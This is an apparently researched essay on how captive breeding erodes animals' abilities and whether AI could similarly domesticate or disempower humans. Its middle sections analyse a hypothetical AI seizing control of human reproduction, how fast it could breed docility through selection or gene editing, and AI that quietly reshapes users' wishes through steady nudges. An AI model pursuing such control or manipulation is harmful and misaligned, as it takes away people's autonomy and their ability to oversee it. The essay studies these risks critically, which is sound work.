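Leaving out fish without offspring can also hide a difference between hatchery and wild fish. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* reports little harm to Chinook salmon in Johnson Creek, Idaho, but its main comparison included only parents with at least one returning offspring. If four of ten wild fish leave five offspring each, and only two of ten hatchery fish do, the hatchery fish have half the reproductive success of the wild ones. The two groups look equal, though, when only the fish with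 offspring are counted. When Christie and colleagues included all the Johnson Creek adults, the hatchery fish had about 63% of the reproductive success of wild fish.

### Fish that do better in the hatchery

In 2012, Christie's group found evidence at the Hood River that captivity favours genetic variants that help fish in a hatchery but harm them in a river. When both were bred in the hatchery, hatchery-reared fish produced almost twice as many returning offspring as wild fish. The wild parents that were most successful in the hatchery had offspring that bred worst in the river. Relaxed selection alone would not make fish better at living in a hatchery, so captivity seems to have selected for some traits.

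Selection for fast growth is one likely reason that hatchery fish survive poorly in the wild. Hatcheries give steelhead plenty of protein-rich food and release them at one year old, while wild fish usually stay in the river for two. Larger young fish are more likely to survive at sea, so the hatchery should favour those that grow quickly. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* describes a direct test of this idea. The offspring of hatchery fish grew faster in the hatchery than the offspring of wild fish, and fewer of them survived under wild conditions. But the fastest-growing families did not survive significantly worse than the others, so fast growth may not be the cause.

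A parent can also affect its young without passing on a changed gene; a hatchery-reared mother, for example, might lay poorer eggs. In *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects in steelhead from the Siletz River in Oregon. In each of 15 sets of crosses, they mated a hatchery male and a wild male with the same two females, one hatchery and one wild. They raised the young in identical conditions and measured gene activity in 120 of them.

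The activity of 385 genes differed between young with two hatchery parents and young with two wild parents. Only five genes differed between young with a hatchery mother and a wild father and young with a wild mother and a hatchery father. If poor eggs from hatchery mothers had caused the 385 differences, these two mixed groups should have differed much more. For most of the 385 genes, activity in the mixed young was roughly halfway between the levels in the all-hatchery and all-wild groups, which fits additive genetic inheritance.

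The evidence is weaker than the contrast between 385 and five suggests. When the researchers randomly divided the fish with two hatchery or two wild parents into two groups, almost 5% of the trials gave at least 385 differences. However, they had already found a similar pattern in Hood River fish, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Some of the differences could come from inherited chemical marks on the DNA rather than changes in its sequence. The researchers did not test which of these genes, if any, make a fish breed poorly in a river.

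### Restoring a lost song

Some abilities disappear because young animals have no experienced adults to copy. The regent honeyeater is an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 left in the wild. Young males learn their song from older ones, and as far as biologists can tell, the song doesn't change after the first year. Zoos founded their captive population in 1995 with nestlings that had not yet learned the wild song, and later kept young males together. The birds apparently copied one another, and as adults they sang something like a juvenile's warble.

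*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) reports that most zoo-bred birds fail to establish a breeding territory or pair with wild mates after release. Their song may be part of the reason, because zoo-bred females prefer the song sung in zoos to the wild song.

Song is also disappearing in the wild, where young males may rarely meet older males. *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* reports that 12% of wild males sing no version of their species' song and instead sound like other species. Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate. But Crates, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *Conserving avian vocal culture*, point out that these males often live where females are scarce, so their songs may not be why they lacked mates.

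Appleby and colleagues tried several ways of teaching zoo-bred males the traditional song of the Blue Mountains, the area where zoos now release them.

| Teaching method | Young males per group | Learned the wild song |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | No |
| Recordings | 9 | No |
| Recordings, small groups | 4–5 | No |
| One adult male | 13 | No |
| One adult male and recordings, small groups | 4–5 | Yes |
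| Two adult males, small groups | 4–5 | Yes |

The birds needed a live teacher, and recordings were not enough. Group size probably mattered too, since practising juveniles overwhelmed the single adult in the large group. But that adult also arrived only after the oldest juveniles had spent two and a half months without a teacher, so the experiment can't show which problem was decisive.

Four of the successful pupils became teachers the following year. Over three years the number of zoo males singing the traditional song rose from two to 32, or 42% of the males. Adding the pupils counted in the paper's text to the original two gives only 29, but that is still a large increase.

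The researchers measured songs, so they don't yet know whether tutored birds breed better after release. By 2021 the traditional song had disappeared from the wild, where most males now sing a version with half as many syllables. Zoo birds are therefore learning a song that wild females may never have heard. Appleby and colleagues think the traditional song is still worth restoring, because the simpler one may be a result of the population's decline.

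### Practice with predators

Teaching an animal to avoid predators is harder, since a mistake with a real predator can be fatal. Trainers usually pair a predator's scent, a model or a carcass with something unpleasant, such as a loud noise or rough handling. The animal should then avoid the predator when it meets one.

Biologists in South Australia tried training greater bilbies, rabbit-sized marsupials that cats and foxes have wiped out across most of their range, to avoid predators. Trained bilbies reacted more strongly to the scent of cats, but after release they survived no better than untrained ones. The release site had few predators, though, so the trained bilbies had little chance to benefit.

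In a later experiment with live cats, biologists kept bilbies for two years in a large fenced area with a small number of feral cats, then released them at a site with more cats, together with bilbies that had never met a cat. More of the experienced bilbies survived than the inexperienced ones. Burrowing bettongs, small relatives of kangaroos, also became warier after living with cats, which is promising but is not itself evidence of better survival.

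Cats kill careless bilbies first, and the survivors' offspring may inherit their caution, so the bilbies may not have learned anything. Either learning or selection would be enough for the immediate purpose of keeping bilbies alive.

The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, shows how difficult it can be to prepare an animal for predators. It has been extinct in the wild since 2002. Biologists released five captive-bred crows in 2016, and three died within days, at least some of them killed by Hawaiian hawks. The team trained later birds by showing them a live hawk while playing crow alarm calls. These birds survived better at first, but deaths mounted again, and in 2020 biologists brought the last five of 30 released crows back into captivity. In 2024 they released five birds on Maui, which has no resident Hawaiian hawks.

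The crow releases had no untrained group living at the same time and place, so they don't show how much the training helped. The early improvement could also have come from choosing a better season or better birds. Even with training, the crows did not survive well enough to found a population.

### Recovery over generations

A lost tradition can sometimes return without a teacher. Crates and colleagues describe captive zebra finches that grew up without adults to copy. Within four generations, their descendants developed a song like that of wild finches, so young finches seem to inherit some preference for that kind of song. Captive regent honeyeaters had not regained their wild song after more than 25 years, although keepers had continued to separate young males from adults.

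Inherited losses in steelhead last at least one generation in the wild. According to CBFish, wild-born fish with two hatchery parents still showed the effect after a full generation of natural selection. The number of generations needed to remove it is unknown. Interbreeding with wild fish may speed the recovery of the hatchery fish's descendants, but it also spreads the harmful variants more widely.

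It is easier to prevent such losses than to reverse them. *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs* (Williams and Hoffman, 2009) reviews methods that include contraception and freezing reproductive cells, both of which can delay breeding so that a population goes through fewer generations before its release. If steelhead lose 40% of their breeding success per generation in captivity, keeping them there for one generation instead of three would leave 60% of that success rather than 22%. Oregon State University suggests changing hatchery conditions so that they no longer favour traits that harm fish later.

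Releasing more captive-bred animals does not always make up for their lost survival skills. *Captive-bred Atlantic salmon released into the wild have fewer offspring* reports that captive-bred fish of both sexes did worse than wild-bred ones, and that their presence lowered the productivity of the whole population.

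## Whether a more capable agent could domesticate humans by selection

Hatchery staff changed steelhead genetically without meaning to, because they decided which fish bred and how the young grew up. An artificial intelligence (AI) with similar control over people might change them too. Most definitions of domestication assume a human manager, but selection would work the same way under any other. The argument that an AI could domesticate humans by selection has five premises:

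1. An agent controls which people have children, or which genetic variants the children inherit.
2. It prefers people who are easy to manage.
3. Docility is heritable.
4. Selection for docility lowers other abilities.
5. The loss persists.

The first three premises would be enough to make people more docile, meaning more willing to accept control without resisting or leaving. But docile people could still be as capable as people are today, so the claim that humans would be diminished depends on the fourth premise.

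### Writers who compare humans with livestock

Few of the writers who make the comparison defend all five premises. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) says that people have bred docile cows that give a lot of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors. He then warns that "we are now creating tame humans who produce enormous amounts of data." He worries that companies and governments will gather data on people who increasingly let algorithms decide for them. This would be taming rather than domestication, since he does not claim that anyone is breeding these humans. His claim about cows is also hard to check, because nobody can test how curious the extinct aurochs was.

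Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to describing selective breeding. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* imagines an AI that values humans for their symmetry. It could get more symmetry by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical person or by engineering "improved" humans, and it would probably keep them in farms. They compare these people to chickens, which farmers bred to lay faster, and to cattle, which farmers don't allow to choose their mates. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, but they use the example to show that an AI could value something about humans and still treat them badly.

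The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes how selection could change humans without a breeder. His 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* considers the everyday use of AI and sets aside events such as human "annihilation, assimilation, or enslavement", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI will influence human evolution. Here’s how* (2024). In *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks writes that evolution could diminish friendship, intimacy, communication, trust and intelligence over many generations, because AI engages these traits most.

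A forum post, *Are we the Wolves now?*, gives the most direct account of how an AI might take control of human breeding. It imagines an AI that first encourages people with preferred traits to have children together, then gradually introduces genetic changes in the name of preventing disease, and eventually replaces natural reproduction with breeding it controls. The post also asks whether this would be bad, since people bred to be healthy and emotionally stable might suffer less. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* also compares humans with wolves, but it is about people coming to depend on AI, which requires no breeding.

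### Control over who has children

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin considered whether humans were already domesticated. He thought they differed from truly domestic animals because nobody had controlled their breeding for long. No people, he wrote, had been subjugated so completely that their masters preserved those individuals who served them best. The only case he could cite of people being deliberately paired for breeding was that of the Prussian army's tall grenadiers.

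Governments have since interfered with reproduction on a larger scale, but not in a way that would domesticate people. US states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, too few to change the average of any trait much in a population that large. China limited many families to one child for more than three decades, which shows that a state can control how many children people have, but it did not choose the parents by temperament.

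An AI could also select people without intending to. Harari imagines a future North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure and brain activity. A citizen whose readings showed anger at a picture of the leader could be in a prison camp the next day. If prisoners stayed in the camps through the years when they would have had children, the regime would be selecting against anger, even if it wanted only to punish dissent. This would be unconscious selection, like the kind that favoured calm animals near early settlements.

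But the same example weakens the second premise. A regime that can detect anger and punish it immediately has less need for people who are calm by nature. Farmers value docile cattle partly because a frightened bull is dangerous and fences are expensive. An AI with good surveillance, persuasive messages or sedatives might find it easier to manage the people already alive than to wait for calmer ones to be born. Even farmers often select mainly for traits other than docility. The chickens in the supplement, for example, changed because people wanted more eggs and meat.

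### How fast docility could spread

Behaviour related to docility is partly heritable in humans. Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and environmental influences on antisocial behavior*, combined the results of 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed about 32% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to additive genetic differences, the kind used in the breeder's equation. That is close to the 35% that Trut's group reported for defensive reactions in foxes.

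However, low antisocial behaviour is an imperfect stand-in for docility towards an AI, because a person who never hits anyone may still refuse orders and a violent person may obey a gang leader. The heritability could also change with people's circumstances. If an AI raised all children in similar conditions, more of the remaining differences between them would be genetic, and selection would work faster.

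Suppose docility has a heritability of 0.3 and the parents in each generation are one standard deviation more docile than average. Average docility then rises by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, so a change of three standard deviations takes ten generations. That is about ten years in foxes, which can breed once a year, and 280 years in humans if a generation lasts 28 years.

To select this strongly, the AI would have to let only the most docile 38% of people have children. Each of those couples would need about 5.3 surviving children to keep the population from shrinking. The AI would also have to keep this policy in place for longer than the United States has existed.

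| Selection for docility in humans | Change per generation, in standard deviations | Years to change by three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The most docile 38% have children | 0.30 | 280 |
| The most docile 5% of men and 20% of women have children | 0.52 | About 160 |
| People one standard deviation more docile have 10% more children | 0.03 | 2,800 |

The second row uses roughly the proportions that Trut gives for the Siberian foxes. Each mother would need ten surviving children to keep the population steady, which is far easier to arrange with foxes than with people. The third row is closer to Brooks's scenario, in which family sizes differ slightly without anyone planning it. That would take about 100 generations, and AI would have to favour docility throughout. This fits a summary of Brooks's paper in Neuroscience News, which says that cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones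 in the near term.

These times are probably too short, because the response slows as selection uses up genetic variation, which seems to have happened in the foxes. A human population of millions has far more variation than the 130 founder foxes had, so its response might last longer.

A change of three standard deviations may also matter less than it sounds. It would make the average person as docile as the most docile person in about 700 is today. Such people already exist, and the calculation doesn't imply that they can't look after themselves.

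### Choosing embryos and editing genes

An AI would not have to stop anyone from having children if it could choose among their embryos. Suppose that each couple produces ten embryos through in vitro fertilization and the AI picks the one whose DNA predicts the greatest docility. Brothers and sisters vary less genetically than the whole population does, because they have the same parents. With a heritability of 0.3, the inherited differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.39, the square root of half of 0.3. The best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with a perfect genetic test the gain per generation would be

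1.54 × 0.39 = 0.60.

That is twice the gain from letting only the most docile 38% have children. A real test would be imperfect. If its predictions correlated at 0.5 with the embryos' true genetic values, the gain would halve to 0.30, and a change of three standard deviations would again take 280 years. But every couple could still have children, so people might object less. The forum post's suggestion that such changes would begin as disease prevention is plausible because parents already have embryos tested for serious inherited diseases.

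Gene editing could be much faster than selection, since it would not depend on the variants that two parents carry. In principle, an AI could make the whole change in one generation. It would still have to wait about 20 years for the edited children to grow up, and several decades more for them to replace the people already alive.

Engineering docility would be difficult in practice because many genes with small effects probably influence it. If each edit raised docility by 0.02 standard deviations, a change of three standard deviations would require 150 edits in every embryo. The AI would also need genetic and behavioural records from a very large number of people to find which variants to change. Harari points out that a government that ordered everyone to have their DNA sequenced and share their medical data would have a great advantage in genetic research. The surveillance he describes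 could therefore provide some of the knowledge needed to engineer people.

Editing would change the side effects as well as the speed. Precise editing changes one variant without altering its neighbours, so it avoids the effects of linkage but not those of pleiotropy. It also adds a risk, because editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place.

With good enough data, an AI that edited genes could choose variants that make people docile without harming their other abilities, or compensate for any harm with further edits. It could also lower those abilities on purpose. Whether the fourth premise holds would therefore depend largely on the AI's goals, whereas under selective breeding it depends on how traits are inherited together.

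### Whether docility would reduce other abilities

The effect of ordinary selection for docility on an ability depends on the genetic correlation between the two. Suppose that both have a heritability of 0.3 and that their genetic correlation is −0.2. Selecting parents one standard deviation more docile than average would lower the ability by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, or 0.6 after ten. The average person would then do worse than about 73% of people today. If the correlation were +0.2, the ability would rise by the same amount.

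The animal experiments don't support assuming a large negative correlation. Selection for low fear of humans did not seem to make junglefowl less afraid of other things, and domestic guinea pigs learned a water maze faster than wild cavies. Dogs do seem less persistent than wolves, and persistence would matter to people who wanted to regain control of their lives. But dogs and wolves differ in much more than tameness, so the comparison can't show that tameness caused the difference.

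Humans may already have gone through a change like this without an outside breeder. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, our ancestors selected one another for lower aggression. The primatologist Richard Wrangham presents the best-known version in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He argues that men in early human groups joined together to kill violent bullies. Over thousands of generations, this would have reduced reactive aggression, the hot-tempered kind people show when provoked or frightened. Wrangham thinks the process began at least 300,000 years ago.

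Part of the evidence is that modern humans have smaller faces and brow ridges than earlier humans, which Wrangham compares to the domestication syndrome. But skull shape is a poor guide to temperament, as the tame Siberian foxes showed. Softer, cooked food could also have made human jaws and faces smaller.

If the hypothesis is right, humans became calmer during the same period that they developed complex tools, art and large-scale cooperation, which is evidence against the fourth premise. Lower aggression may even have helped, because people who can tolerate strangers can learn from more people.

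Wrangham also argues that proactive aggression, which is planned, did not fall the way reactive aggression did. Even-tempered people still organize wars and rebellions. An AI that bred only against hot tempers might therefore get people who rarely lash out but can still plan its overthrow. To prevent that, it would have to select for obedience, and the self-domestication hypothesis gives no reason to think that obedience responds to selection in the same way.

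### The dispute over human brain size

Some researchers think human brains have shrunk recently, which would make humans more like domestic animals. A commonly quoted estimate is that the average man's brain shrank from about 1,500 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over the past 20,000 years, a loss of 10%. As with pigs and dogs, part of this could be due to smaller bodies. To explain the whole loss, people would have to have become 34% lighter if the slope between brain and body size is 0.25, or 13% lighter if it is 0.75.

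The anthropologist John Hawks examined this explanation in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (2011). He found that braincases had shrunk over the past 10,000 years by more than changes in weight or height would predict. He concluded that selection had favoured smaller brains, but the measurements don't show why.

DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, used almost 1,000 skulls of humans and their extinct relatives to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. They estimated that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that brains shrank because people had come to rely more on shared knowledge and group decisions, and used ants to illustrate how life in a complex society can affect the brain.

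Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) disputed that the decline happened in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* They objected that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, and very few from the period when brains supposedly began to shrink. They reanalysed the data, found no recent reduction, and concluded that human brain size had been stable for about 300,000 years.

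Uneven samples can easily create a false decline in brain size. Suppose, using invented figures, that braincases always average 1,450 cubic centimetres in a large-bodied population and 1,300 in a small-bodied one. If 80% of the old skulls but only half of the recent ones come from the large-bodied population, the sample average falls by 45 cubic centimetres, from 1,420 to 1,375.

The best way to settle the dispute would be to measure many skulls from one region in every period, together with bones that show body size. Even a confirmed decline in brain size would be weak evidence that docility reduces people's ability, because a decline 3,000 years ago would have come nearly 300,000 years after Wrangham proposes self-domestication began.

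### Whether the change would last

If an AI stopped selecting people, their genes would not change back by themselves. But ten generations of selection in a population of millions would leave most of the genetic variation in place. Selection in the opposite direction could then restore the selected trait's original average about as fast as it was lost, over centuries.

That recovery would also require conditions that favour less docile people. Predators and hunger create such conditions for feral animals, though Australia's feral pigs still have small brains after up to 200 years. People who remained safe and well fed after the AI lost control might face no such pressure. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence is wasteful in a stable, predictable environment, because the human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at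 rest. A population with reduced abilities might therefore stay that way, or lose more.

This reasoning is weaker for people with plenty of food, because saving energy might not let them have more children. In harsher conditions, selection might favour larger brains again. Klotz cites research showing that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, which fits the idea that a large brain helps an animal cope with new problems.

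Cloning would make recovery much harder than breeding would. If everyone descended from one cloned person, almost no variation would remain for selection to act on. Unlike feral pigs, people could edit the lost variants back in if they had kept records of earlier human DNA and the necessary technology. They would also have to want the change, and very docile people might not.

### Whether an AI would want to breed humans

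The biology can show what selection would do, but not whether an AI would ever carry it out. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no motive to dominate anyone because they have no drive of their own to preserve themselves or compete for resources. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them goals that help them survive. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their instructions.

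Domestication doesn't require a drive to dominate. Farmers breed calm cattle because they want milk, and the hatchery staff wanted more steelhead in the river. An AI could also get the goal of domesticating humans from its users. Harari expects AI to obey its human masters and help a small elite consolidate power. If such an elite wanted a docile population, the AI could select for docility without wanting anything for itself.

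Heylighen has another argument against the idea that a capable AI would seek power whatever its final goal was. He says so many variables interact in the real world that no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome, so an AI can't pursue a single goal with perfect efficiency. But selective breeding doesn't require anything close to perfect efficiency. Belyaev's team changed the foxes' behaviour by using a gloved hand and a simple grading scale to choose which ones to breed.

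Heylighen also thinks that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. This could protect people, since much modern writing defends their freedom to choose partners and have children. But people have also written approvingly about eugenics and, at much greater length, about breeding animals. He himself says that the real problem of alignment is whether an AI would apply the right values to humans.

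Yudkowsky and Soares object for almost the opposite reason. They think an AI could easily have goals that conflict with human survival, and that it would have no use for humans. People keep cows because they can't yet make milk and meat more cheaply in other ways, and with better technology they would keep far fewer. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that an AI that valued people as historical relics might only store a record of them. Another page of the supplement, *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, mentions an AI that stops humans from reproducing and gives the last generation a modestly comfortable life. There would be no later generations to domesticate in either case.

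*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers outcomes closer to domestication. It suggests that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to edit it too, much as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. Such an AI might also let humanity develop but steer the changes towards its own preferences. These are examples of how a small amount of care could go wrong, not predictions.

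People also keep animals for reasons other than usefulness. They still breed horses for pleasure, although engines have replaced them in most work, and they breed pugs mainly for their looks. An AI that enjoyed having humans around might breed them for company, and docility could then matter more than any skill. This would require the AI to have a very particular taste for humans, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider unlikely.

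Their objection most weakens the version of the argument in which breeding takes centuries. An AI only slightly more capable than people might not be able to control human reproduction for ten generations (280 years). A much more capable one could edit embryos instead, or replace humans with something that served its purpose better. Slow selective breeding therefore requires an AI that can keep control for that long but never finds a quicker method.

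An AI that needed people to repair machines or do research might also select for skill, as breeders did with homing pigeons and herding dogs. Selecting for two traits at once slows progress in each. If docility and skill were equally heritable and genetically unrelated, and the AI gave them equal weight, each would increase 71% as fast as it would if selected alone. Docility would then take about 400 years to increase by three standard deviations.

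If an AI valued some human abilities, that would not protect the rest. It might want people who were excellent at assigned tasks but poor at organizing without permission. Breeders have made some dogs highly trainable, but few pet dogs in Udell's test opened the food container, even when they were alone.

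## Loss of human skill and independence without genetic change

Breeding people for docility would take centuries, but a person who stops practising a task because a capable system does it can lose the skill within a few years. A beginner who uses the system from the start may never learn the skill. Schools and employers may then stop teaching it, because the work gets done without it.

A skill could disappear from a profession as fast as its members retire. Suppose careers last 40 years, equal numbers of people enter each year, and all current members have the skill but no newcomer learns it. After 20 years half of the profession still has it, and after 40 years nobody does. This loss involves no genetic change, so the next generation could still learn the skill if someone taught it.

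Losing a skill is different from losing independence. A doctor who can no longer read a scan without help may still help decide how the hospital uses AI, and highly skilled people can still have no say in how they live. Most of the experiments measure skill, but the main arguments about AI and independence are about control.

### An AI that satisfies its users

Many AI safety researchers want AI systems to do what people intend, which is called intent alignment. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this isn't enough, because an AI can also change what people intend. An AI that aims to win people's approval can solve their problems, or it can make their wishes simpler and easier to satisfy. Mitelut et al. expect capable systems to drift towards simplifying people's wishes, even if they are truthful and don't seek power.

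People might not notice that they are losing independence. According to one theory that Mitelut and colleagues describe, the brain compares the expected result of an action with the actual one, and people feel in control when the two match. The results can match even if someone else influenced the goal, so people could still feel in control.

In the extreme case, people would still have food and shelter and feel in control, but they would have little influence over their future. Mitelut and colleagues call this the "domestication" of humans. It requires no genetic change, so biologists would more likely call it taming.

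They define a person's agency at time *t* as the total value of the goals open to that person:

*F*ₜ = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ).

Each *g* is a goal that would promote the person's well-being, and *f* scores it by how valuable and achievable it is. A simple total can hide losses. If three goals score 4 each, the total is 12. If an AI then raises one to 13 and eliminates the other two, the total rises to 13. Mitelut and colleagues therefore multiply the new score of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. But an eliminated goal scores zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so their formula adds no penalty for the worst losses. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of each decline would fix this.

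They also simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. When the person's valuation of each option drifted at random, all four stayed in use over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it predicted the person would value most and made that option slightly more valuable. The AI's influence was 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person ended up choosing the recommended option almost every time.

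Such a small push can matter because it is always in the same direction. Random pushes of one unit up or down mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about 100 units after 10,000 steps. A steady push of 0.005 units per step adds up to 50 units by then and matches the typical random change after 40,000 steps. However, the simulated person never gets bored or deliberately tries something else, so the result shows how options could disappear, not how likely this is. Limiting how far the AI could change an option's value kept all four options in use.

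One objection is that people already give up some freedoms for safety and the benefits of living together. Mitelut and colleagues accept this but ask who would have the right to make that bargain for everyone, and whether handing nearly all control to AI could ever be safe.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats too many of these people risks losing their work or their obedience.

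If AI did this work more cheaply, companies and governments that kept relying on people would fall behind those that didn't. Governments would then have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to the public because they depend less on its taxes.

Giving everyone an income from AI profits would help people pay for what they need, but it could also make them dependent on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using one institution to protect people from another can move the problem rather than solve it.

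They also expect people to stop learning skills before AI can do the work. If medical students avoid a specialty because they expect AI to take it over, hospitals will run short of specialists and have a stronger reason to automate. The students' expectation could therefore help bring about that automation, or leave hospitals short of specialists if the AI turned out to be worse than expected.

Kulveit and colleagues write that, in the worst case, people would resemble cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed and house them. The comparison doesn't depend on how breeding changed cattle, because an aurochs, their wild ancestor, would have no more influence than a dairy cow if it were locked in the same barn.

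The argument is weaker if people can keep political power without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable influence because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it already had strong democratic institutions. But pensioners and Norwegians still live in societies that depend on human workers and officials, so these cases are only a partial test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice the loss of influence and respond.

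### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

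In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The detection rate was only 25.3% even with the AI on, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become less attentive in general, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The doctors may also have hurried because they had more patients, but the study had no record of how long they spent looking.

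Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate before and after, about six per 100 colonoscopies. Any loss of skill may therefore have mainly affected the detection of less serious growths, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest change for advanced adenomas.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

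| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors only appear to have kept much of their improvement, because three of them, who had found fewer polyps from the start, did just 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. Among the other four, detection was 37.5% before the AI and 38.8% after its removal. After adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss in either group.

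The study's results are consistent with a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The doctors also spent months working without AI in the last phase, so they could have lost some skill and then regained it.

A larger study by Okumura and colleagues found no loss of skill while doctors were using AI for some patients. It followed 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while those who found fewer showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, cautions that it covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. Because these doctors also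 alternated between using AI and working without it, the result is good evidence that alternating need not cause a loss like the one in Poland.

### Students and programmers

For beginners, the danger is that AI improves their work without improving their skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people repeatedly did better with AI but then, without it, did no better or worse than they otherwise would have. The results varied considerably with how the AI help was designed. A tutor that gives answers instead of hints lets the student skip the reasoning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), concluded from work on high-school mathematics that generative AI "without guardrails" can harm learning.

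*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants first solved puzzles alone, then could ask for simulated AI help, and finally worked alone again. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

People who asked for help may already have been struggling, although the first test gives some idea of their starting ability. A fairer comparison would be between everyone offered cheap help and everyone offered costly help, whether or not they used it. The experiment measured only short-term learning, so it doesn't show whether the participants would have caught up with more practice.

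*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, tracking 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked in practice records for a pattern that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to teams for two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

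Among newer users who reached the ICPC after AI tools became available, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to do better without AI. The researchers suggest that some programmers use AI to support their practice while others use it as a substitute for it, and that mainly the first kind qualify for contests that forbid AI. But nobody assigned programmers to use AI, so motivation could explain both how they used it and how fast they improved. The comparison also leaves out anyone whose skills suffered too much to qualify.

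These studies don't show how much skill people are losing overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that controlled experiments measure learning on a small scale, while records of everyday AI use cover many people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. A company could see its programmers produce more each year without noticing that new ones were learning less.

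### How this compares with captivity

The experienced doctors are a poor match for captive-bred animals because they had learned their skill before the AI arrived, whereas zoo-born tamarins had never learned to move through a forest. The closest human equivalent would be a doctor who had used AI since the first day of training. The colonoscopy studies provide the least evidence about such doctors, since even the less experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

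Practice should restore many human skills more easily than it prepares captive animals for release. A released animal may die before it has learned to avoid predators, while a doctor can practise under supervision. Regent honeyeaters seem unable to change their song after their first year, but human adults can learn most professional skills. The Norwegian results fit either a quick recovery or no loss. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure a clear loss first and then test whether practice reversed it.

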